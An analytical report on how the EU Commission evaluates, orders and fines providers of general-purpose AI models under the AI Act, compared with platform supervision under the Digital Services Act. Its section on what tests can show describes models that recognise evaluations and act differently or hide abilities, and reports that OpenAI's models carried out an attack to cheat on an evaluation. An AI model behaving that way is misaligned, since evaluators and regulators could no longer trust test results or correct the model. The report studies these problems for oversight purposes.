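The current text of the European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for an evaluation. The first, to check whether a provider meets its duties, covers every general-purpose model but applies only if the information the Commission has already requested is insufficient. The Office would therefore have to ask Heron for its test results and reasoning before asking for the model.

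The second ground is to investigate systemic risk, for which the Office needs neither an earlier request nor a suspected breach. Article 92 allows such an investigation "in particular" after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel, so an alert is the typical trigger but is not required, although Christoph mentions only alerts when summarising this ground.

The second ground covers only models in the upper tier, but the Panel can send an alert about any general-purpose model. If the Panel warned about a model below that tier, the Commission might have to move the model up before it could investigate the risk. Neither ground applies to models that do not count as general-purpose, and ESM3 probably does not.

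On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board. Uuk reports that the Board's next meeting is expected in early March 2027, so an urgent evaluation before then would presumably need a written consultation. The Office may also choose to talk to the provider about its internal testing and safeguards before requesting access. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access.

### What access the Commission can demand

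The Act mentions programming interfaces, source code and other "appropriate technical means and tools". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted 13 days before enforcement began, is much more specific and lists the kinds of access below. The right-hand column gives illustrative uses based on Heron.

| Access | What evaluators could do with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface | Send the model thousands of attack requests, as a customer could, and count how many it answers |
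| Internal access | Test versions that customers cannot use, such as the model without its filters |
| Source code | See how the filters and monitoring work |
| Model weights, the numbers the model learned in training | Train the model further, to bring out abilities that it refuses to use |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check whether a thief could copy the model, or whether a test environment has a route to the internet |
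| System state during an interaction | Inspect and change what is happening inside the system while the model answers |

The Commission can demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the list of access types is not exhaustive. However, the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. For example, officials probably could not demand Heron's weights just to check its copyright policy.

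The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline, and it can also set a minimum speed and capacity. The minimum matters because a provider could ruin an evaluation by making it slow. Suppose evaluators want to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at an attack less than 1% of the time. By the same calculation as in Heron's tests, they need 299 straight failures. If each attempt takes eight hours, the test takes 50 days when the provider allows two attempts at a time, but only two days when it allows 50.

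The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise Heron could read the test questions and train its model to refuse exactly those requests, or work out what the Office suspects. But with this logging off, someone who stole an evaluator's password could copy the weights of a dangerous model without leaving a trace in Heron's records. It would make sense for the evaluators to keep their own logs, out of the provider's reach, though the regulation does not expressly require this.

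### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can find outside experts by publishing a call for applications and keeping a standing list of suitable people, by appointing members of the Scientific Panel directly, or by using a procurement procedure under the EU's financial rules.

The European Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that an expert shares with a provider when judging whether the expert is independent. It must also consider earlier evaluations the expert did for the Commission, and the expert's contracts with the provider or any of its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. Contracts with competitors matter because a firm that earns most of its money from one AI company might judge another too harshly.

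A contract within those 12 months does not automatically disqualify a candidate; the Commission only has to take it into account. A strict ban might leave too few candidates, because companies hire outside evaluators to test their models, and the people with the most experience of such tests are likely to have had a provider as a client. Christoph describes the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess the most advanced models as even thinner than the AI Office's own staff.

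Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and have suitable security arrangements. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that basis only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

The Office is also trying to raise the standard of the evaluators that providers choose for themselves. At a workshop attended by 19 organisations in July 2026, it presented a system for scoring these evaluators on skill and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. If the Office adopts this system, providers would find it harder to satisfy the Code of Practice by hiring a friendly or inexperienced tester.

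### The Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel gives the AI Office expertise that its own staff lack. Its 60 members, appointed on 1 June 2026 for renewable two-year terms, chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Most work at universities, according to the European Commission's page on the Panel. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the members send alerts, advise on which models belong in the upper tier and help to develop tests. National authorities can also ask for help, so the Lithuanian officials investigating exam software could request the Panel's advice through the AI Office.

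*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) limits the Panel to 60 members, at least four-fifths of whom must be nationals of countries in the EU or the wider European Economic Area. If there are suitable applicants, each of these countries has between one and three members. During their term, members cannot work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

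The Panel started later than the Commission had planned. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission intended to rely on the Panel's alerts during the year when providers had duties but the AI Office could not yet enforce them. Applications stayed open until September, and the Commission did not announce the members until June 2026, so there was no Panel to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

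### How an alert works

The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the Panel to send a qualified alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the upper tier. In the second case, the alert can lead the Commission to designate the model.

Suppose one member learns that Heron's filters fail whenever a request is written in Maltese. The case could then go through these steps:

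1. Members may start work on an alert on their own initiative. If they need documents from Heron, a member appointed to lead the work (the rapporteur) can ask the AI Office to have the Commission request them. At least a third of the members, or 20 out of 60, must support this. The Office can refuse but has to give reasons.
2. The alert must name a contact at the provider, describe the facts and explain the Panel's concern.
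3. At least a simple majority of all members must vote for it. With 60 members, that means 31, so a member who doesn't vote has the same effect as one who votes no. The Panel's own rules may soften this by treating silence as consent.
4. The Office has two weeks to decide whether to act. The period starts only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first.
5. If the Office decides to act, it informs the AI Board. It can then request information, evaluate the model or ask the provider to take measures. Three Panel members advise the Commission on what to do.

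The Office can also close the alert, and the implementing regulation does not require it to give reasons. It must give reasons when it refuses the Panel's request for documents, which is a much less important decision. Requiring the Office to explain why it took no action on a warning from at least 31 experts would be an easy improvement.

Panel members receive a fee for tasks that the AI Office requests, but apparently not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. This is slightly odd, because the Panel's independence matters most when it raises something the Office has not asked about.

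### No alert or evaluation so far

By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Panel had sent a qualified alert or that the AI Office had ordered an evaluation under Article 92. Either may have happened without being made public. The Panel must publish its opinions and recommendations unless they contain confidential information, but the rules do not clearly require it to publish alerts. Still, the Commission had publicly gone no further than requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the November open letter to EU leaders asked it to follow those requests with evaluations.

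The Panel has influenced enforcement in a less formal way. At a special meeting with Virkkunen on 9 October, its members discussed the summer's incidents, how well people can still monitor new models, and AI systems that help build better AI systems. They then contributed questions to the information requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

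For questions like these, an alert would have added little, because the Commission already knew about the incidents and could write to the companies without one. An alert would be more useful for a danger that the Office had overlooked or preferred not to pursue. The Panel may not be ready to issue one yet, since on 23 November its members were still discussing the scope of their first work on cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

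Some testing is under way without any announced use of Article 92. Stanciuc (2026), in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are testing Chinese models alongside American and European ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so officials need no formal power to examine it. Companies can also volunteer access, as Anthropic did when it offered ENISA its Mythos model. Formal evaluations matter most for a closed model whose provider does not want to cooperate.

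### How many people do the work

Press reports and official statements give several figures for the AI Office's staff, and they count different things:

| Number of staff | Date | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | June 2026 | The whole AI Office |
| More than 40 | June 2026 | Its AI safety unit |
| 36 | July 2026 | The unit that evaluates models |
| 71 | July 2026 | The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit together |
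| About 40 | During 2027 | Extra posts expected in those two units |
| At least 160 | By 2030 | Pour Demain's recommendation for supervising general-purpose models |

The first two figures come from Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Stan's figure of 36 probably refers to the same unit, and the difference may come from how each source treats vacant posts. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the combined figure of 71 and the plans for 2027.

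About half the Office therefore works outside the two units most involved in enforcement. The European Commission's page on the Office lists six units, some of which promote AI, such as "Excellence in AI and Robotics". A critic who cites 36 staff and an official who cites 140 may both be right, but 140 is misleading as a count of people who can test a model.

The Code's drafters expected 5 to 15 companies, so a unit of 36 would have between two and seven people per company to read its reports, follow its incidents and run any tests. If the Commission fills all 40 new posts, the two units will have about 111 people, about 49 fewer than Pour Demain's figure. The gap is probably larger because the compliance unit also works on other parts of the Act.

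Christoph explains that Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people because the Office's projected staff and budget looked inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. Christoph adds that the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, was larger and had experience from competition cases. The AI Office has since become responsible for many products as well as models. These are good reasons to expect a shortage, but they do not show that 160 is the right number, which depends on how many evaluations the Office wants to run itself and how many it can give to outside experts.

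The Office was also slow to fill two senior posts. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that it had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until December 2025. At that point it still had no lead scientific adviser to oversee the science behind its work on general-purpose models. The advertisement for the adviser post put particular emphasis on testing and evaluating these models (Euronews, 2025).

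Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had become the AI Office's Lead Scientific Advisor by the time enforcement began. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* describes the role as supporting the scientific assessment of models. In early November the Commission's website still listed Abate as a member of the Scientific Panel. The page may be outdated, but if it is accurate, the Office's Lead Scientific Advisor also has a vote on whether to send the Office a warning. The Panel's rules require independence from AI companies but do not mention independence from the Commission.

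### What a test can show

Tests are better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If Heron's model breaks into a hospital's network once under realistic conditions, the evaluators know that it can, but even a long run of failed attempts would not rule out the possibility.

A more awkward problem is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Suppose a model would help with an attack in 10% of real conversations, but always refuses when it recognises a test. The rate that evaluators observe is

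observed rate = (1 − a) × b

where a is the share of tests that the model recognises and b is its rate of harmful behaviour otherwise. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the evaluators see harmful behaviour in 0.1 × 10% = 1% of cases. Running ten times as many tests would only give them a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

Evaluators could correct for this if they knew a. Dividing 1% by 0.1 gives the true rate of 10%. But if they thought the model recognised only half the tests, they would divide by 0.5 and conclude that the rate was 2%. It is hard to estimate a from the model's answers alone, since a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. This is a strong argument for the deeper kinds of access in the 2026 regulation. Evaluators who can inspect and change a system's internal state may be able to find signs of suspicion, or suppress them and see whether the behaviour changes.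 With access to the weights, they can also train a model to use abilities it had been hiding.

These methods are incomplete. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement from a separate group of 40 experts set up by the United Nations, warns that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. It leaves open whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can understand and plan around them, a doubt that also applies to tests.

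The Hugging Face attack was partly a failure of testing. According to Stan, OpenAI's models carried it out to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. If nobody had noticed, the result might have looked like an excellent score. The UN panel's most immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked.

That lesson also applies to the Commission's own evaluators. Regulation 2026/1755 requires outside experts to protect confidential information, but its evaluation rules do not cover how to contain a model during a test. An evaluator with employee-level access and a badly configured network could cause the kind of incident the evaluation was meant to prevent. The Commission could address this in its contracts with experts, preferably before the first evaluation.

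### Effects that appear only in wide use

Even a perfect test of a model would miss some risks, because they depend on how many people use it. Suppose a chatbot's answers nudge one user in 200 towards a particular party. If 40 million voters used the chatbot, it would shift 200,000 votes. But an experiment with 2,000 people, half of whom talk to the chatbot, would probably not detect the effect. The difference between the groups would typically vary by about 2.2 percentage points by chance, more than four times the size of the effect. To detect it reliably, researchers would need about 157,000 people in each group.

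In that example, the harm is present in each conversation but too small to see. In other cases, each answer is harmless or even sensible. For example, 1,000 hospitals might use the same model to order medicines, with each normally ordering 100 packs of a drug every week. After a news report about a possible shortage, the model might recommend that each hospital order two extra weeks' supply. An evaluator testing the model for one hospital would call this prudent. But the supplier would receive orders for 300,000 packs instead of 100,000, and the advice itself might cause the shortage.

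Evaluators could simulate many hospitals at once, but they would have to think of the scenario first. They would also need market data on how many hospitals rely on the model and what they use it for.

The Office is considering a form of testing that would cover some of this. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, invites proposals for "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. They might see the model itself, the company's monitoring systems and incident files, and records of how its staff use the model. A workshop in January 2027 will discuss how long evaluators should stay, what they could publish, and which risks this method suits best.

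Embedded evaluators would be well placed to notice when a model behaves well in tests but badly in daily use. They could also check whether a company's written answers match what its engineers know. But they would see only one company's records, and a provider often doesn't know what its customers' products do. In the hospital example, the supplier would probably notice the problem before anyone inside the AI company did.

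## Orders, binding commitments and fines

Suppose outside evaluators test Heron's safeguards and find that they stop only half the gangs, when Heron had estimated 90%. The Commission could order Heron to improve the safeguards, accept a binding commitment from the company, take the model off the market or impose a fine. It needs different evidence for each, and it does not always have to show that Heron broke the law.

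### Three kinds of order

The European Commission's *Article 93*, the current text of the provision, allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level;
- restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it.

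These requests are orders in practice, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

The Commission's power under Article 93 to order compliance covers Articles 53 and 54 but, surprisingly, not Article 55, which deals with systemic risk. Article 53 contains the duties on documentation, copyright and training summaries, and Article 54 requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. If Heron failed to report a break-in, the Commission could fine it or demand the facts in a request for information, but Article 93 would not clearly let it order Heron to file the report. Legislators may have expected the power to order mitigation measures to cover Article 55. The Commission can use that power to address weak safeguards, but filing an overdue report is hard to describe as a mitigation measure.

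### Does the Commission have to find a breach?

The Commission can order mitigation only after an evaluation. The wording does not require a breach, and Article 92 allows an evaluation purely to investigate systemic risk. The Commission can therefore evaluate a model and order mitigation without alleging that the provider did anything wrong.

However, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 164*, part of the preamble, presents mitigation, withdrawal and recall as ways to enforce "compliance with the obligations", and evaluations as a way to investigate possible infringements. A provider's lawyers could therefore argue that legislators meant these powers only for companies that had broken a rule.

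The articles are a better guide than the recitals, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot add a condition that legislators left out. Legislators tied the power to order compliance to duties and the power to order mitigation to a concern about risk, so they probably meant different things. Article 82 also provides a precedent, since it allows authorities to act against high-risk systems that comply with the Act.

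Often the answer won't matter, because Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks and the Commission can treat a neglected risk as a breach. It matters when a provider has met its obligations and the model is still dangerous. Suppose Heron's 90% estimate was sound in March, but in June someone publishes a way to bypass the filters. Heron has arguably broken no rule until it has had time to react, but hospitals are in as much danger as if it had.

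The power to order mitigation also matters when Heron and the Commission disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The Act sets no limit, and the Code of Practice lets Heron define one in its own framework, so the Commission would struggle to call Heron's choice a breach. It could still impose its own view by ordering mitigation.

The power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model has no separate condition. Read literally, the article requires an evaluation before the Commission can demand a better filter, but not before it can take the model off the market. Christoph describes these measures as the most extreme response to non-compliance or serious systemic risk, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini expects them "in serious cases". Both descriptions are sensible, but the article contains neither limit. It does allow these measures only where "necessary", and withdrawal isn't necessary if a filter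 would be enough. The Commission would probably want an evaluation anyway, because a court would ask how it knew that nothing milder would work.

### Binding commitments

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider of an upper-tier model offers during this dialogue to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. A provider cannot settle a copyright case this way, because the provision covers only systemic risk.

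A useful commitment has to be specific enough to check. In the earlier example, Heron's model added €200 million of damage a year without safeguards. If the safeguards stop a share *s* of the gangs, the remaining damage is

€200 million × (1 − s)

To keep this at or below €50 million, *s* must be at least 75%. Heron could promise to have outsiders measure *s* every three months, and to let only vetted security firms use the model's cyber abilities whenever *s* falls below 75%. The Commission could verify whether Heron kept this promise, whereas a promise to maintain strong safeguards would give it almost nothing to enforce.

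Christoph compares this procedure to EU competition law, where a company can also end a case by making binding commitments, without a finding that it broke the law. But competition law requires the Commission to publish a summary of the proposed commitments and allow at least a month for comments. The AI Act has no such step, so hospitals, for example, would have no right to comment on commitments that concern attacks on them.

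In competition law, the European Commission can also fine a company simply for breaking its commitments. *Article 101* of the AI Act, the provision on fines for model providers, covers failure to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93". A commitment that the company offered is arguably not a requested measure. To be safe, the Commission might have to order the company to do what it had promised, and fine it only if it disobeyed the order.

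### The procedure for a fine

The European Commission needs to open formal proceedings only to impose fines. Under its Regulation 2026/1755, it can request information, evaluate a model and order measures without them. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore receive an order over the summer's incidents even if the Commission never opens the proceedings that Bloomberg's sources expect.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to answer and can ask for more time. The answer can be up to 50 pages long, plus supporting evidence.

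The company can also see the Commission's file at this stage, but not earlier. It gets the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. Normally only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the rest unredacted, and they may not share it with the company. The company has no right to see the Scientific Panel's internal documents, so it may never learn how the Panel's members argued about an alert.

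A provider facing an order has fewer procedural rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the rule that gives model providers the rights in Article 18 of Regulation 2019/1020. As with AI systems, the provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before the order is made, or gets a hearing afterwards if the matter is too urgent.

### Urgent measures

Regulation 2026/1755 allows the Commission to take interim measures before proceedings open, including a ban on making a model available. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find, at first sight, that the provider has infringed the Act.

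Because of this second condition, the Commission cannot use the power designed for emergencies if a model becomes dangerous through nobody's fault. It would have to order a withdrawal under Article 93 instead and rely on the urgency exception to skip the hearing.

A provider could also challenge the power to order interim measures itself. The Commission created this power in an implementing regulation, based on two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for fining proceedings. Neither mentions interim measures. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it keep a model off the market, but it did not cite Article 93 as the legal basis for the regulation. A court may have to settle this in the first urgent case.

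### Reopening and review

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by a formal decision. It can reopen them if measures did not work, the provider broke its commitments, the decision rested on incomplete or misleading information, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. The Commission still has to prove an infringement before it can impose a fine.

The time limit for a fine is much like the one in the draft rules for AI systems. It runs for five years from the end of the conduct and restarts after each investigative step, up to a maximum of ten years. Even an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts it, so a provider can't use talks to let the time limit expire. If the conduct behind the Hugging Face attack ended in July 2026, the October requests moved the deadline from July to October 2031. Further steps could extend the deadline to July 2036,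 or later if a court case suspends the time limit.

On appeal, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. The Act gives it no such power over orders. The Court can annul an unlawful order under the EU's general rules, but it cannot rewrite it. An appeal does not automatically suspend the order. If a case lasted two years, a withdrawn model would probably be obsolete by the time its provider won, so the main dispute would be over whether to suspend the order at the start.

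### How large a fine can be

Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine. The provider may have infringed the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, failed to carry out an order, or refused access for an evaluation. The ceiling is the same for all four:

ceiling = the higher of 3% of worldwide annual turnover and €15 million

The 3% applies to turnover in the preceding financial year. For a company with a turnover of €200 billion, the ceiling is therefore €6 billion. For a company with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is only €9 million, so the ceiling is €15 million, which is 5% of its turnover.

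The two amounts, €15 million and 3% of annual turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the ceiling stays at €15 million, so it weighs more heavily the smaller the company is. For a start-up with €20 million in turnover, it is three-quarters of a year's revenue. Fines on small firms for breaking the Act's other rules are capped at the lower of two amounts, but Article 101 has no such exception. A start-up would have to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

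Article 101 also applies the 3% ceiling to refusing information or access, so Christoph is wrong to give a lower one of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which sets them for companies that give wrong information to national authorities or notified bodies. A lower fine for refusing an evaluation would give a provider that expected to fail it a reason to refuse. Under a 1% ceiling, a provider with a turnover of €200 billion would risk a fine of up to €2 billion for keeping the evaluators out, compared with up to €6 billion for the infringement they might find.

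When setting a fine, the Commission considers how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. It must also take account of commitments under Article 93 and the Code of Practice. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but does not specify when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be. The AI Office can clearly fine a company for each day it defies the Office over an AI system. If the company defies an order about a model, the Commission may have to impose a second fine instead.

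### Punishing the past and preventing harm

A fine punishes a company for what it has already done, so the Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must look at what the company knew, or should have known, at the time. Heron would be at least negligent if it stopped testing after 20 failed attacks because it feared what the next ten would show. It would not be negligent if it tested thoroughly and somebody later invented a new kind of attack.

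An order is meant to prevent future harm. Heron's state of mind is weak evidence of how its model will behave, because a careful company's model can be as dangerous as a careless one's.

Fines and mitigation orders also require different evidence. To impose a fine, the Commission has to establish that a violation occurred. Article 101 sets no standard of proof, but in competition cases the EU's courts place the burden on the Commission and give the company the benefit of the doubt. They would probably do the same for fines under Article 101. To order mitigation, the Commission needs a serious concern supported by an evaluation, which it can have even if harm is unlikely.

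A simple calculation shows why that makes sense. If a measure would remove a danger completely, it is worth taking when

probability of harm > cost of the measure ÷ size of the harm

Suppose Heron's model might help cause an attack costing €5 billion. A filter that prevents this costs €10 million, so it is worthwhile if the probability of the attack is above 0.2%. Withdrawing the model costs its users €1 billion, so it is worthwhile only above 20%. If evaluators put the probability at 2%, the Commission should order the filter and leave the model on the market. The Act does not require this calculation, but its requirement that measures be "necessary and appropriate" leads to much the same result, since harsher measures need stronger evidence.

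| Decision | Must the provider have broken the Act? | What the Commission must show |
|---|---|---|
| Order to comply | Yes, Article 53 or 54 | An unmet duty |
| Order to mitigate | No, on the wording of Article 93 | Serious and substantiated concern after an evaluation |
| Order to restrict, withdraw or recall | Article 93 does not require it | That the measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Interim measure | Yes, at first sight | Urgency and a risk of serious damage |
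| Fine | Yes; defying a request or order also counts | Intent or negligence |

The last row shows how a risk can lead to a fine. Heron may have broken no rule when the Commission orders it to improve its filters, but the Commission can fine it for ignoring the order.

### What a withdrawal can achieve

Withdrawal is easiest when a model runs only on its provider's computers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the United States government ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, the last on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter against the weakness that had prompted the order.

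The order rested on export controls, not on a law about AI risk, but it shows that a provider can withdraw such a model quickly and that a withdrawal can go much further than the authority demanded. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely omit how a system should return to service. Article 93 also lacks a procedure for lifting an order.

A withdrawal can also cause the kind of failure it is meant to prevent. In the earlier example of 1,000 deployers sharing one model, switching the model off without warning would make them all fail on the same day. The Commission could reduce this risk by setting a date in advance or temporarily exempting critical users, although neither would suit an emergency.

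The Commission can order a model's removal from the EU market, but a gang elsewhere could still use it to attack a hospital in Lyon. Better safeguards everywhere may therefore protect Europeans from cyberattacks more than a withdrawal in Europe alone.

Stopping a model also does not undo what it has already done. Perez warns that stopping an agent at one point may leave its activity running elsewhere. Switching off OpenAI's agents would not have removed the malicious files from RubyGems, and the registry had to delete them itself.

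### Open weights and internal models

When anyone can download a model's weights, its provider can take down the official copy but cannot delete the copies others have made. If there are 10,000 of these and a recall leads people to delete 99% of them, 100 remain, and any one can be uploaded again. The people who keep their copies are likely to include those the recall was meant to stop.

A recall can still work against accidents. If an open model gives dangerous advice about medicines, hospitals have good reason to stop using it once they hear about the recall. But to stop criminals from using an open model, the Commission has to act before release, when there is only one copy to control.

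A model that only its maker's staff use presents the opposite problem. The company can switch it off at any time, but there is nothing to withdraw or recall because the model isn't on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that the Act may cover models they never release. Recital 97 supports this, because it exempts a provider's own model used for purely internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a public chatbot might not be exempt.

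Even if the Act covers a model that has no customers, the power to order mitigation fits it better than the power to order withdrawal or recall, because mitigation does not depend on the model having customers. After an evaluation, the Commission could require the company to cut the model's internet access, limit what its agents may do without a person's approval, or stop using it for certain work.

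## Systemic risk in platform law and in the AI Act compared

The European Commission has hardly begun to use its powers over AI models, but it has supervised systemic risk on large online platforms since 2023 under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA's strictest duties apply to very large platforms and search engines. The Commission's list of these services had 28 current entries on 6 November 2026, including Facebook, TikTok, Google Search and Temu.

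The DSA does not define systemic risk. Article 34 lists four kinds that these services must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy and non-discrimination;
- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being, and gender-based violence.

### The yearly cycle

Suppose a video app notices that teenagers who watch one clip about dieting soon see little else. The DSA deals with this in a cycle, which *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) sets out with the article numbers:

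1. At least once a year, the company assesses the risks of its service, including those that its recommendation and advertising systems create (Article 34).
2. It takes reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, such as changing what the feed recommends (Article 35).
3. An independent auditor, which the company chooses and pays, checks whether it has met its duties. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes and the company reports on what it did about them (Article 37).
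4. The company publishes the assessment and the audit report, but may remove confidential passages (Article 42).

Under Article 40, researchers vetted by the authorities can also request internal data to study systemic risks, and other researchers can use data that is publicly accessible on the service. The Commission alone enforces the duties on systemic risk and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, according to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*.

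The AI Act has no equivalent of several of these steps:

| | Digital Services Act | AI Act, upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a company in | Number of users | Capabilities of its model |
| Meaning of systemic risk | Four broad categories | One definition with several conditions |
| How the harm spreads | From user to user | Through products built on the model |
| Outside check | Yearly audit | External evaluators under the Code of Practice, with exceptions |
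| What the public can read | Assessment and audit reports | At most a summary |
| Researchers' right to data | Yes | No |
| Highest fine | 6% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### What the companies wrote

The first published assessments were nearly all long PDFs, but DSA Observatory's *DSA risk assessment reports* (2024) found that they varied dramatically in scope and substance. Snapchat's was more than 200 pages long, while those of TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X were about 90 pages each. Google covered YouTube, its search engine, maps and other services in a single report.

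Some variety in platforms' risk assessments is reasonable, since a marketplace and a social network have different problems. But companies also defined the same risk differently. EFF, an American digital rights group, noted that TikTok spent eight pages on elections and public debate without mentioning networks of fake accounts or attempts to manipulate its recommendations. If another company counts both, a reader can't tell which service is safer.

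The reports do not seem to have improved much over time. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society organisations, compared two sets of reports from services including Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, TikTok and X. Liberties found "no meaningful evolution" in how companies describe and address threats to public debate and elections. EPD adds that companies do not disclose whom they consulted or whether the consultation changed anything. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law came to a similar view in a separate review of three rounds of assessments, from 2023 to 2025. In EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), it identifies five major gaps and doubts that the assessments can provide meaningful accountability in their current form.

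These groups campaign for stricter regulation of platforms, and they could read only the published versions. The first official overview of systemic risks was more favourable. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* reports that the overview listed many dangers but judged the companies' countermeasures effective. However, *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique, found that the overview described the companies' own documents in detail but was much vaguer about which independent research it had used.

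### What the auditors checked

In the first round of audits, most opinions on compliance with the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risk were positive, and only X received a negative one, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). Auditors declined to give an opinion in four cases where the Commission was already investigating.

A positive opinion is weak evidence that a service is safe. Auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process, linked each risk to a countermeasure and kept its paperwork in order. A company could pass these checks even if it estimated the risk poorly. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) also points out that most major platforms chose the same Big Four accounting firms for these audits. Burnat and Davidson's warning that AI audits could become a ritual therefore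 has a precedent.

### Three fines

The Commission had imposed three fines under the DSA by early December 2026. The table uses the dates in the Commission's list.

| Company | Case opened | Fine | Time taken | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | €120 million, December 2025 | Nearly 24 months | Lack of transparency, including towards researchers |
| Temu | October 2024 | €200 million, May 2026 | 19 months | Inadequate risk assessment |
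| AliExpress | March 2024 | €550 million, July 2026 | 28 months | Inadequate risk assessment and mitigation |

The Temu case is the most useful for AI because the Commission fined the company for assessing a risk badly, without having to show that Temu had itself broken safety law by selling a particular toy. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) explains that Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own marketplace, and did not properly examine how its recommendations and paid influencers might spread illegal goods.

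The Commission had an independent organisation buy and test products from Temu's site to show that Temu had underestimated the risk. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could choke a child. The Commission could do something similar under the AI Act. If Heron, the imaginary provider, reported that its safeguards stopped 90% of criminal gangs and the Commission's evaluators found that they stopped half, the gap would be evidence that Heron had assessed the risk inadequately.

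AliExpress's failings included too few staff, flawed measurements and too little attention to its recommendation and advertising systems, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AliExpress handed €550 million DSA fine* (2026). *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the company called the fine disproportionate and plans to appeal.

Both fines for poor risk assessment concern goods that somebody could buy and test in a laboratory. Cases about what people see online have moved more slowly. On 6 November 2026, almost 33 months after first opening proceedings against TikTok, the Commission preliminarily found that the company had not properly assessed or mitigated the "rabbit hole" effect, in which its feed keeps showing a user similar videos about subjects such as sadness or body image (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility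 for Its Rabbit Holes?*). TikTok can still contest the finding.

In December, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had identified the risk of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram but had not taken effective action against it. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk stayed largely the same through Meta's first four annual assessments.

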